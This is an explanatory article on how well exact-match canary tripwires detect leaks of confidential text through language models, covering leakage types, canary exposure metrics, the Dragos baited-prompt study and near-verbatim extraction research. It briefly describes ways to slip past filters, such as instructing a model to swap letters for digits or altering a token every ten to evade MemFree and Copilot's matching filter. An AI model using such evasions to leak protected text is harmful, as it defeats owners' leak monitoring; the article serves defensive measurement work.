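# What exact-match tripwires miss when AI models paraphrase, summarize or infer secrets

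## What is an exact-match tripwire, and what counts as a leak?

An exact-match tripwire detects when confidential text has leaked. Someone plants a unique string, called a sentinel or canary, beside the text and sets a program to search for it in places where it should never appear, such as a chatbot's answers, a network log or a public website. If the program finds the string, character for character, it raises an alarm. The method takes few resources and is very reliable within its limits. Those limits matter more now that language models handle so much confidential text, because a model can reveal what a document contains without copying any of it.

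Suppose a manufacturer circulates this (invented) memo among its managers:

> CONFIDENTIAL. The company will close its Leeds plant on 14 March, with the loss of 412 jobs. Ref. K7Q2-XV9M-41TD.

The reference at the end is the sentinel, a string of twelve randomly generated characters with no meaning. The security staff record the string and have a program search for it in every answer that the company's AI assistant gives to outsiders. The program only compares characters, so it doesn't require any information about the memo's subject or which part is secret. If an outsider gets the assistant to print the whole memo, the output includes the reference and triggers the alarm. The staff can then be nearly certain where the text came from, because hardly anyone would type those twelve characters by chance.

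The same trick also works when a developer puts a sentinel in a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), training data, or a benchmark (a set of test questions for comparing models).

### From honeytokens to canaries

People in computer security had the idea well before it was applied to language models. In February 2003 the programmer Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the word "honeytokens" in an email that Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded to a mailing list on honeypots. Honeypots are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, and a honeytoken applies the same principle to a piece of information. The information should not be moving across the network, so if it does, something is wrong. On the same day Knobbe (2003), in *Re: RES: Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, quoted a suggestion that closely resembles the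 Leeds memo: a Word document with a tempting title, filler text and a meaningless twenty-character "tracking number".

An article on honeytokens from Symantec (2003) shows how simple an exact-match tripwire can be. The owner of a database adds a fake credit card number, 4356974837584710, and writes a one-line rule for a program that inspects network traffic. The rule raises an alert whenever those sixteen digits appear in the traffic. The article also mentions older uses of the same idea, such as map-makers who reportedly drew in bogus towns to catch competitors copying their maps. *A New Way to Catch a Hacker* (Thompson, 2003) describes a security manager who seeded corporate memos with particular typos and then watched the network to see where the typos appeared.

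The fake card number is bait with no honest use, so any contact with it is suspicious, even if the thief takes nothing else. The Leeds memo, by contrast, is genuine, and its sentinel can reveal a theft only if the thief takes the sentinel too.

Machine learning took up the idea to answer another question: does a model memorize rare items in its training data? Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" to training text and then tested whether the trained model had retained the number. They did not simply wait for the model to print it. They computed how probable the model rated the planted sentence, did the same for every other number that could have filled the slot, and ranked the results. If *R* is the set of possible fillings, the canary's exposure is

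exposure = log₂|*R*| − log₂(rank).

With a billion possible nine-digit numbers, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30, the maximum, and a canary ranked 1,000th has about 20. Each extra point halves the number of guesses that someone with access to the model's probabilities needs to find the canary.

In their experiment, the planted number ranked first out of the billion possible numbers. Yet when the model continued the phrase "The random number is" on its own, the most likely next digit was 0, and the canary begins with 2. A program that scanned the model's ordinary output for 281265017 could therefore have missed the number, even though the model had plainly memorized it. Canary tests like this are more sensitive than an exact-match tripwire, but the tester needs access to the model's probabilities and has to know the canary's format.

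Benchmarks can use a sentinel to detect contamination. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, includes a randomly generated identifier. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of memorization by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, describes a companion test that checks whether a model gives that identifier an anomalous probability. If the model does, text from the benchmark was probably in its training data, and its score may reflect recall more than skill. Developers can also search for the identifier before training and remove the pages that contain it.

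Sentinels are still in regular use. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, seeded two million AI prompts with them and found three breaches at AI providers. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave each visiting scraper (a program that collects web pages) its own set of tokens, then asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites. When a chatbot consistently repeated tokens that only one scraper had received, they could tell which scraper was supplying it. Many of the chatbots relayed material that the sites had served only to search engines' scrapers.

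### Secrets in the weights and secrets in the context

If the Leeds memo was in the training data, whatever remains of it is spread through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the memo is instead in the prompt, the assistant's stored memory or a document the assistant has just retrieved, it is an in-context secret, and the model can copy the full text.

Whether a model memorizes a sentinel can depend on whether it could copy the sentinel from its input during training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite rough drafts of emails whose finished versions ended in a four-digit code. In some runs, the draft also contained the code. Those models learned to copy it and could not recall it when the researchers removed it from the input, even after extensive repetition in training. In other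 runs, the code was blanked out of the draft, so the model had to produce it from the sender's name and the surrounding text, and recall could become reliable. The number of repetitions alone is therefore a poor measure of what a model has memorized, and a code that appears in an output may have come from the input or from training.

An assistant with the memo in its prompt can easily reproduce the reference, but a model trained on millions of documents, with the memo appearing only once, may never learn it. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries in the training data of Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, and found no sign of memorization when a canary was as rare as one sequence in a billion. Even 10,000 insertions gave an exposure of only 10, too low for their extraction methods to recover the canary. But if managers had discussed the closure in dozens of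 emails, in different words and without the reference, a model trained on those emails could plausibly learn that the plant is closing without learning K7Q2-XV9M-41TD. Hartmann and colleagues note more generally that a model can memorize facts, which text can express in many ways, as well as strings.

There are also canary tests for prompts. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) hide a canary among the private examples in a model's prompt and check whether anyone who sees only the output can tell it was there.

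### Five kinds of leakage

The table shows six things that the company's assistant might write to an outsider while it has the memo in its context.

| What the assistant writes | Kind of leakage | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole memo, ending "Ref. K7Q2-XV9M-41TD." | Verbatim | Yes |
| "The company will close its Leeds plant on 14 March, with the loss of 412 jobs." | Verbatim, sentinel left out | No |
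| "The company will shut its Leeds plant on 14 March, with the loss of 412 jobs. Ref. K7Q2 XV9M 41TD." | Near-verbatim, sentinel altered | No |
| "About four hundred people in Leeds will be out of work by spring, when the factory stops production." | Semantic | No |
| "The company will employ 2,218 people in Yorkshire at the end of March." | Aggregate | No |
| "I would hold off on signing a lease near the Leeds plant." | Inferential | No |

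Verbatim leakage is exact copying of the protected text. Near-verbatim leakage is copying with a few words or characters changed, here "shut" for "close" and spaces for hyphens. Semantic leakage is restating some or all of the protected text's content in different words. The paraphrase in the table omits the exact date and number but still reveals enough for a journalist to report the story.

Aggregate leakage happens when a total, average or other statistic reveals a protected fact that helped determine it. The Yorkshire figure does not mention Leeds, but a reader can subtract to get 412 if they know that the company employed 2,630 people in the county in February and that no other site there is hiring or firing. Without those facts, the reader learns very little, so how much an aggregate reveals depends on what the reader already knows.

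Inferential leakage lets an observer work out a protected fact that the output does not state. The advice about the lease is a mild case, because a shopkeeper who hears it will suspect that something is about to happen to the plant, though perhaps not what. The border with semantic leakage is blurry. "The Leeds plant won't need a catering contract after March" never states that the plant is closing, but readers will understand that it is. A workable rule is to call a leak inferential if the output doesn't assert the fact in any wording and the reader has to take a further step, however short, to reach it.

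Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that found three forms of plagiarism from training data in GPT-2, an early language model much weaker than today's: word-for-word copying, paraphrase and the reuse of core ideas. An exact-match search is built to find only the first. Further training on new text seemed to eliminate word-for-word copying of the original training data, so a tripwire would have recorded the leak as fixed.

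The lower rows in the table are leaks only if the information came from the memo. The assistant could have written the paraphrase from the news if a local paper had reported the closure a week earlier, or guessed it if the plant had been losing money for years. Hartmann and colleagues raise this difficulty for attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows part of a record uses a model to deduce the rest. A correct deduction may show only that the model has learned how such records usually look. To show that the model memorized this record, a tester has to compare it with a model trained on the same data without the record. (Membership inference, which tries to establish only whether a record was in the data, is a separate problem.) A random sentinel makes most of this work unnecessary, because nobody can guess it and no newspaper has printed it. If it appears, it came from the memo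 or a copy.

### Altered sentinels and missing sentinels

The five silent rows in the table come from two failures, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the output contains the sentinel in a form the search program doesn't recognize. The assistant may have changed its hyphens to spaces, put it in lower case or split it across two lines. This weakness is as old as the method. Thompson's 2003 article already noted that thieves could hide the string from the search by compressing and password-protecting what they stole. With a language model, a one-sentence instruction can disguise the string. Hartmann and colleagues cite work in which telling a model to write "4" for every "a" and "0" for every "o" was enough to get text past content filters. In principle, the search program can catch many of these changes by ignoring case and punctuation, decoding common encodings and accepting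 strings that are one or two characters off. New disguises can get around each fix, but the output still contains some form of the string to search for.

In the other failure, the output reveals the secret but omits the sentinel. Looser matching doesn't help, because the output contains nothing to match. This problem is more fundamental, and it can happen without anyone trying to steal the secret. Anyone who summarizes the Leeds memo for a colleague will keep the plant, the date and the number of jobs, but will drop the reference because the colleague has no use for it. A competent model does the same. The sentinel is good evidence because it is unconnected to anything else, but that also means a summary has no reason to include it.

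One solution is to make the sentinel meaningful. Seiden and colleagues used ordinary details in a short biography, such as a person's home town, which might be New York for one scraper and Los Angeles for another. The town is relevant to questions about the person, so a chatbot may repeat it when answering one. The manufacturer could likewise write 412 jobs in one manager's copy of the memo and 417 in another's, and see which number leaks. One match proves little when many people come from New York, so Seiden and colleagues put ten tokens on each site and looked for consistent agreement. In the memo example, some managers would also be working from a false figure. The method also fails if the detail is lost in paraphrase, as when either number becomes "about four hundred".

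### Scoring a detector

Two rates are needed to compare detectors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real leaks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The detector's advantage is TPR minus FPR, which is one for a perfect detector and zero for one that guesses at random.

Suppose a tester collects 200 of the assistant's answers, of which 100 leak the closure in some form and 100 are harmless. The tripwire flags the 20 leaks that reproduce the reference and no harmless answers, so its TPR is 0.20, its FPR is 0 and its advantage is 0.20. A second detector, designed to detect leaks by meaning, flags 70 of the leaks and 15 of the harmless answers, for an advantage of 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. A third detector flags every answer, so its TPR and FPR are both 1 and its advantage is 0.

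Choi and colleagues use the same two rates, and they know which cases contain the canary because they insert it into the prompt themselves, with probability one half. The detector then uses the output to predict whether the canary was in the prompt. The researchers report accuracy, where 50% means no measurable leakage. In a balanced test like this one, accuracy is one half plus half the advantage, so the tripwire above would score 60% and the other detector 77.5%.

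Advantage gives missed leaks and false alarms the same weight, which can mislead once a detector is in use, because real leaks are usually rare. If 100 answers in 100,000 leak the closure, the tripwire finds 20 of them and raises no false alarms. The rival finds 70 but also flags about 15,000 harmless answers that someone has to read. A company with two security staff might sensibly prefer the tripwire, despite its lower advantage, or run the rival only on the answers that worry it most.

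The TPR also depends heavily on which leaks the tester puts in the sample. The tripwire scored 0.20 because 20 of the 100 leaks included the reference intact. It would have scored 1 if all of them had been complete copies of the memo, and probably 0 if they had all been summaries.

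## What do exact-match tripwires catch reliably?

An exact-match tripwire works best when somebody copies the sentinel intact and the copy appears somewhere the owner is watching. The search program won't miss such a copy, and the alarm is almost certainly not a coincidence.

### The odds of a chance match

Suppose a computer generates a sentinel of 128 random bits, which takes 32 characters to write in hexadecimal (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so unrelated text has at most one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of matching the sentinel at any given position. If the program checks 10¹⁵ positions, roughly a petabyte of plain text, the chance of even one false match is at most

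10¹⁵ × 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

This holds even if the text isn't random, as long as the sentinel is random and whoever wrote the text had never seen it. Searching for two million different sentinels at once raises the figure only to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Shorter strings are more likely to produce false matches. The reference on the Leeds memo has twelve characters, each a letter or digit, which allows about 4.7 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Over the same petabyte, the chance of a false match could be as high as 1 in 4,700, which is still acceptable for one company's chatbot. A nine-digit number, like the canary that Carlini and colleagues planted, would appear by chance about a million times in 10¹⁵ positions of random digits.

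In practice, false alarms come from routine activity, such as an employee pasting the memo into the assistant to test it, or a backup program copying the file where the security staff keep their list of sentinels. The string really was copied in these cases, but nobody stole anything. The staff can investigate a handful of such alarms. A detector based on meaning can also raise false alarms on text that only resembles the secret.

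### Two million baited prompts

Moore's 2026 study of AI providers shows what the method can do in practice. A company that sends a prompt to an AI model often can't tell who handles it. Many models run on the servers of inference providers, which are firms that sell access to models. A router such as OpenRouter may pick the provider for each request. Every firm that handles the request can read the whole prompt and the answer.

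Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. The prompts carried unique web links and credentials, including keys to accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the keys worked but opened only empty accounts that logged everything. If anyone tried a key or opened a link, the researchers could trace it to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

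The team found attackers stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach began in mid-July. The largest involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider, each in a single request, during a few short windows in late October. The attacker took every request sent in those windows. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, and tried to add new users to keep access. These actions produced tens of thousands of logged calls to AWS.

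The keys also gave clues about where the theft took place. Some came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, and no provider has confirmed it. In another case, someone used secrets from two providers at almost the same time from a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker had compromised both.

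A disclosure by Together AI, an inference provider, partly confirms Dragos's account, as described in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). One of the company's AI coding agents had put a credential in a public code repository. An intruder used that credential to download stored samples of customers' prompts, searched them for more credentials and tested the ones they found, five of which were Dragos canaries.

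A second provider, Phala, reported that an attacker had taken over one of its servers and could read requests as the server processed them. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the affected period as 21 October to 8 November, which overlaps with the windows in late October. But Dragos has not named its three providers, so the match is only suggestive.

### Resellers and privacy settings

Some of the leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, requests go to whichever seller offers the lowest price. Some sellers listed models cheaply, switched on logging and read what came through. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand. Customers could end up on the marketplace without choosing it, because a separate router was quietly forwarding some of its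 traffic there. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

The study also tested the promise on OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* (ZDR) page that a provider under this setting "will not store your data for any period of time". In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR flag. Moore commented that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The flagged requests don't prove that those providers broke the promise, since an intruder who copies requests as they arrive doesn't need stored data.

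The evidence against one Chinese AI lab was more direct. Between July and October, its systems opened the secret links in more than half of the baited prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so asking for privacy gave no visible protection. The same thing happened when the prompts went to American companies that resell the lab's models. Dragos did not name the lab, but Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026).

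MiniMax had published an explanation two days earlier, which the anoni.net community summarizes in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The company's security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, logged them and opened some automatically. MiniMax said it had deleted the links and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding paths it had confirmed, and had found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties.

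If that account is right, many of the alarms came from a scanner, not a person reading customers' prompts. An alarm proves that a string got out and that something acted on it, but not why. Even so, the lab's systems had kept links from requests marked ZDR. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) adds that the systems typically opened the links two to three days after Dragos sent them.

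One link is harder to explain as routine scanning. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters to the provider, and so inferred that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That inference may go slightly too far, because a log of extracted links, like the one MiniMax described, would also have contained the whole link. The episode does show that somebody kept the link for more than three weeks and that people looked at it. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on the episode or on later attempts to download private code repositories that the prompts had mentioned.

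On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, some purely as a precaution. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter also said that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and that it was adapting Dragos's method to run such checks continuously. By 1 December it had not named the three providers, and neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached.

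### Why the bait worked

Dragos had in effect made the sentinel the most valuable part of the prompt, so a thief had a reason to copy it exactly. An AWS key or link with one wrong character is useless. Someone passing on the news in the Leeds memo, by contrast, has no use for its reference.

The researchers also didn't need to see where the stolen prompts went. The security staff in the Leeds example can search only the answers and logs they have access to, which don't include those on a thief's laptop. But a thief who uses a stolen key reaches an account the researchers control, and one who opens a link reaches their web server. The researchers can search the logs there, where no legitimate user has any reason to appear.

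Each key was sent only once, so every alarm also identified the route that key had taken, which helps rule out other explanations. In the largest breach, for example, all the keys had been sent to one provider during a few short periods. If someone had stolen Dragos's own list of keys, keys sent to other providers and on other days would presumably have shown up in the logs too. If all two million prompts had shared one key, Dragos would have learned little more than that someone was reading them.

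### What the bait could not catch

The study could detect only readers who used the key they found. Someone who took notes on a prompt's business plans or medical details but left the key alone would have gone undetected, as would a cautious thief who suspected a trap. Together AI's intruder revealed themselves by searching for credentials. An intruder who downloaded the same samples to learn about the customers would have left no trace in Dragos's logs.

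A provider could also have trained a model on the prompts without being noticed, because training doesn't use the keys to log in to anything. The researchers could later have prompted the model for the keys, but each key was sent in only one request, so the model may well not have memorized it, as with the rarest canaries in Smart Compose. A model could still have learned a fact that many customers' prompts repeated in different words.

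Dragos also had no sentinels in real customers' requests, so no alarm recorded attackers copying them. It concluded that the attackers had almost certainly done so, because the providers processed those requests alongside the bait. This is very plausible, but it is an inference from how the servers handled traffic.

For these reasons the three breaches are a minimum. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* describes an earlier study whose count is also a minimum. The researchers tested 28 paid AI routers and 400 free ones, and 17 of the free ones touched AWS keys that the researchers had planted. The other 383 free routers may still have been unsafe, because their operators could have read the prompts and ignored the keys or saved them for later.

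Testers may need to watch a tripwire for longer than they expect. The Feishu link surfaced after 24 days, and one large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. A tester who stopped watching after a week would have recorded no activity on either link.

### What silence proves

Silence does prove something, and the amount is easy to calculate. Suppose a fraction *p* of trials results in a copied sentinel that the tripwire would see. The probability that *n* independent trials all stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so much silence would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

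(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the manufacturer's security staff run 3,000 independent trials on the assistant and get no alarms, the upper bound on the rate of sentinel copying is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A higher rate is still possible, but it would have produced at least one alarm more than 95% of the time.

With a bound of 0.1%, an assistant that gives a million answers a year could still copy the sentinel 1,000 times. The staff would need three million silent trials to lower the bound to one in a million.

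The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose a provider's servers are breached on some days and not on others. If a tester sends 3,000 prompts in one afternoon, the outcomes all depend on whether the servers are breached that day, so they count as roughly one trial of how often breaches happen. Spreading the prompts over 30 separate days gives about 30 trials. If no alarm goes off, the upper bound on the share of breached days is still about 10%, even assuming every theft would trigger an alarm. Similarly, sending an assistant 3,000 copies of one polite question reveals little about what it would do when an outsider tries to trick it.

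Above all, the bound covers only copying of the sentinel. To extend it to leaks of every kind, the staff have to know the tripwire's true-positive rate (TPR):

upper bound on all leaks ≈ 3/(*n* × TPR).

With the TPR of 0.20 from the earlier example, 3,000 silent trials put an upper bound of about 0.5% on the overall leak rate. With a TPR of 0.02, the bound is 5%. If the assistant leaks only through summaries that always omit the reference, the TPR is zero and there is no bound, so all 3,000 answers could have given away the closure. The staff can't get the TPR from the silent log, so they have to measure it separately on answers they already know to be leaks.

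## How much do they miss when text is edited or paraphrased?

Measuring a tripwire's true-positive rate requires a collection of known leaks. Researchers have built several, mostly by getting language models to continue passages from their own training data. They usually searched the outputs for an exact copy of the protected text, not for a sentinel. That search would catch a word-for-word copy of the Leeds memo that left off the reference, which a tripwire would miss. However, one changed comma in a long passage would break the match, while a tripwire could still catch the passage if its short sentinel survived.

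An exact search caught 88% of the leaks in one study. In another, it identified 55% of the passages that a model was liable to leak. In both studies, most of what leaked was copied or nearly copied, so exact search would probably do much worse on real paraphrase.

### A filter for copied phrases

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested exact matching under nearly ideal conditions. They had the model's whole training set and could check each token (a word or piece of a word) before the model output it. If a token would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data, their filter, MemFree, set that token's probability to zero, so the model had to pick another.

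The training set was the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, which is too much to search at every step. The researchers therefore stored its phrases in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. To store a phrase, a program runs it through several hash functions (fixed formulas that turn any text into a number) and switches on the bits at the resulting positions. To look up a phrase, the program computes its positions the same way and checks whether all of those bits are on. They always are for a stored phrase, so the filter never misses one. Occasionally they are also on for a phrase that was never stored, because other phrases switched on the same bits, and then the model is blocked from using a harmless token. The researchers kept the filter down to 1.6 gigabytes by storing only phrases that occurred at least ten times, since models mostly memorize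 repeated text.

The filter blocked every stored phrase, but the output often still resembled the training text. The researchers gave models from the GPT-Neo family the first 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 50 with the real continuation. When the filter blocked an exact phrase, a model might misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", then continue the memorized passage. In some cases, changing one token after every ten was enough to get past the filter. A company that blocks its sentinel this way could therefore turn verbatim leaks into near-verbatim ones that its tripwire can't detect.

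Near-copies were also common with no filter running. The researchers measured them with BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many short phrases two texts share. They counted a continuation as approximately memorized if it scored above 0.75 against the original. By that standard, an exact search missed up to half of the passages the models had memorized.

Ippolito and colleagues warn that their threshold of 0.75 may capture both too many cases and too few. They chose it by looking at examples, and a human judge might not regard every output above it as a copy. It would also miss fluent paraphrases, which share few phrases with the original and would score well below 0.75. The factor of two is best read as a rough estimate that includes near-copies but not paraphrases.

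The researchers also found that small style changes got memorized code past an optional filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, that was meant to block suggestions matching public code. CopyBench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether models reuse the events and characters of copyrighted fiction as well as its sentences, since a model can copy a plot without repeating the wording.

### Adding up the near-copies

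A model's output varies between runs, so each passage has some probability of leaking. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that probability, counting near-copies as well as exact ones.

They take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and ask how likely it is to produce the other 50 (the suffix). For an exact copy the answer is easy to compute. If the suffix consists of the tokens *x*₁ to *x*₅₀, then

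P(exact) = P(*x*₁ | prefix) × P(*x*₂ | prefix, *x*₁) × … × P(*x*₅₀ | prefix, *x*₁ … *x*₄₉).

A single pass through the model gives all fifty factors. The researchers call a passage extractable if the product is at least 0.001, or one chance in a thousand.

To include near-copies they use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. They count edits in tokens and accept any continuation within five edits of the true suffix. The near-verbatim risk is the combined probability of everything they accept:

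P(near) = Σ P(*v* | prefix), summed over every *v* within five edits of the suffix.

There are too many near-copies to add up their probabilities directly. Even with only two substitutions allowed, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than a trillion acceptable continuations. Sampling is slow too, because finding no near-copies in a small sample is weak evidence that they are unlikely. If their combined probability is 0.01, a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A reliable estimate of a 0.001 risk takes about 100,000 samples.

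The solution is a version of beam search that keeps a shortlist of 20 partial continuations. At each step, the program extends each one with the 40 most likely next tokens, which makes 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the last token, it skips that cut, discards any of the 800 that are more than five edits from the suffix, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a lower bound on the true risk, because the program knows the probability of each near-copy it finds but may miss others. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

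Memorized text rarely includes a token outside the shortlist of 20. If a 50-token continuation has a total probability of 0.001, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 0.87. At most nine of its tokens can differ from the model's first choice, because any such token has a probability of at most one half, and ten of them would bring the total below 0.001.

The researchers' worked example is a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and LLaMA 1 13B, an early open model from Meta. When the model simply takes the most likely token at every step, it produces a slightly altered version of the suffix, which has a probability of 0.1477. A traditional test looks only at that continuation, finds that it doesn't match and reports no verbatim memorization. Yet the exact suffix has a probability of 0.1431, so the model would print it about one time in seven. A third version, also slightly altered,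 has a probability of 0.0671. Together the three give

0.1477 + 0.1431 + 0.0671 = 0.3579.

Including all the other near-copies that beam search found brings the total probability to 0.716. Repeated prompting would therefore produce an exact or near-exact copy of the passage at least five times in seven, and an exact search would catch only about a fifth of those leaks (0.1431 out of 0.716).

Cooper and colleagues call that fraction the verbatim share. If all the leaks are copies or near-copies, it is the true-positive rate of an exact search for the whole suffix. The median share was 27.5% for Llama 2 7B, a later Meta model, across extractable passages of *Gatsby*, and 0.03% for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from another developer, on passages from Wikipedia. These figures are upper bounds, because the study's search may have missed some near-copies.

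The researchers also counted how many passages were extractable at all. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

| How the tester decides that a passage is extractable | Exact copies only | Up to five edits allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the single continuation built from the likeliest tokens | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Looks for a total probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

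In the bottom row, the exact test finds 55% of the passages that the looser one finds, and the simplest test, at the top left, finds 24% of them. The extra passages are unlikely to be coincidences, because the researchers ran the same tests on 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the model's training data ended and found almost nothing at any setting.

For some passages, an exact search would never find a match, however many times a tester sampled from the model. Llama 2 70B had 1,606 passages of *Gatsby* that were extractable only as near-copies, and in 1,289 of them the exact text had a probability of zero. This can happen because the model samples only from its 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it can't produce the exact text if even one of the tokens needed is outside that list. The near-verbatim risk for passages like these went as high as 0.86. In one case with a risk of 0.777,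 the edit was a single space after the dash in "money—that".

No single correction factor can turn a count of exact copies into a count of all copies. On *Gatsby*, the share of extractable passages that an exact test missed rose a little with model size, from 32% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 70 billion. The total number of extractable passages rose much more, from 240 to 4,324. In another model family, Pythia, larger models put much more of their probability on the exact text of Enron's emails. Results for confidential emails may therefore differ from those for a famous novel, which exists in many editions with different punctuation.

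### Would the sentinel survive?

The edits in this study were changes of spelling, punctuation and minor syntax. A short sentinel has a fair chance of coming through edits like these. Suppose that it takes up ten tokens of a 50-token passage and that the model substitutes five tokens at random. The chance that all five substitutions miss the sentinel is

(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) ≈ 0.31.

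With one substitution the chance is 0.80, while an exact search for the whole passage would fail every time. Real edits cluster around spaces and punctuation marks rather than falling at random, which is a good reason to leave the hyphens out of a reference like K7Q2-XV9M-41TD.

If the sentinel is random, accepting strings that are one or two characters off costs almost nothing in false alarms. Each of the twelve characters in the Leeds reference could change to any of 35 others, so the number of strings within two substitutions of it is

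1 + (12 × 35) + (66 × 35²) = 81,271.

A chance match therefore becomes about 81,000 times more likely. The chance of a false match in a billion characters of the assistant's answers is still at most about 1 in 58,000. Over the petabyte in the earlier example, the program could raise about 17 false alarms, so a search on that scale needs a longer sentinel. Using 32 random hexadecimal characters reduces the risk of a false match in the petabyte search to about 3 in 10¹⁹.

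Ordinary prose doesn't allow nearly as much slack, because people who have never seen a document often write phrases that also appear in it.

### When loose matching finds too much

A dispute about copyrighted books centers on the danger of matching prose too loosely. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts). Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid. Cooper is an expert but not a neutral one, having led the beam-search study and worked on several of the papers behind the standards at issue.

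The disputed metric counts a word in a book as covered if it falls within any run of five or more consecutive words that also appears in the model's output. The researchers split each book into excerpts and prompted the model 100 times with a summary of each one. A book of 300 excerpts therefore yields 30,000 outputs, or roughly 100 times as much text as the book. Because a match anywhere in the book counts, a phrase like "two cups on the table" (Cooper's invented example) can easily turn up by chance in that much text. The summaries may also have given the model some of the book's wording. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but Cooper doubts this was enough. They ran no control that would show how much of the coverage was spurious.

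Cooper says the usual minimum for a claim of memorization is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The longest matches in the same paper ran to hundreds of consecutive words, and Cooper accepts those as genuine. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed cut-offs with a statistical test that calibrates how high a score, including a near-verbatim one, must be to support a claim of memorization.

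However, a 37-word minimum wouldn't work for catching leaks from a prompt, because a short answer can do as much harm as a long one. "Leeds closes on 14 March" is five words long and gives away most of the memo. Researchers use the minimum to rule out coincidence when they want to prove that a model memorized a public text. For the ordinary text of a prompt, a checker that can't take account of meaning has to accept either many misses or many false alarms. A random sentinel avoids this trade-off because it is short and very unlikely to appear by chance.

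### Leaks from an agent's context

The studies so far concern text in a model's weights. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, tested secrets placed in a model's context. They attacked four AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks). Two kept a memory of past records, one answered questions from a small store of documents, and one passed private data to and from software tools. They ran each agent on five commercial models. They checked for leaks by exact matching, then read 200 of the outputs and labeled by hand how much each one revealed.

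Of the 200 outputs, 100 leaked nothing, 88 contained an exact match and revealed the full secret, and 12 revealed part of a secret without an exact match. Exact matching therefore had a true-positive rate of 0.88, a false-positive rate of 0 and an advantage of 0.88. The sample is small, so even if the 200 outputs were selected at random, the miss rate could plausibly be from 7% to 20%.

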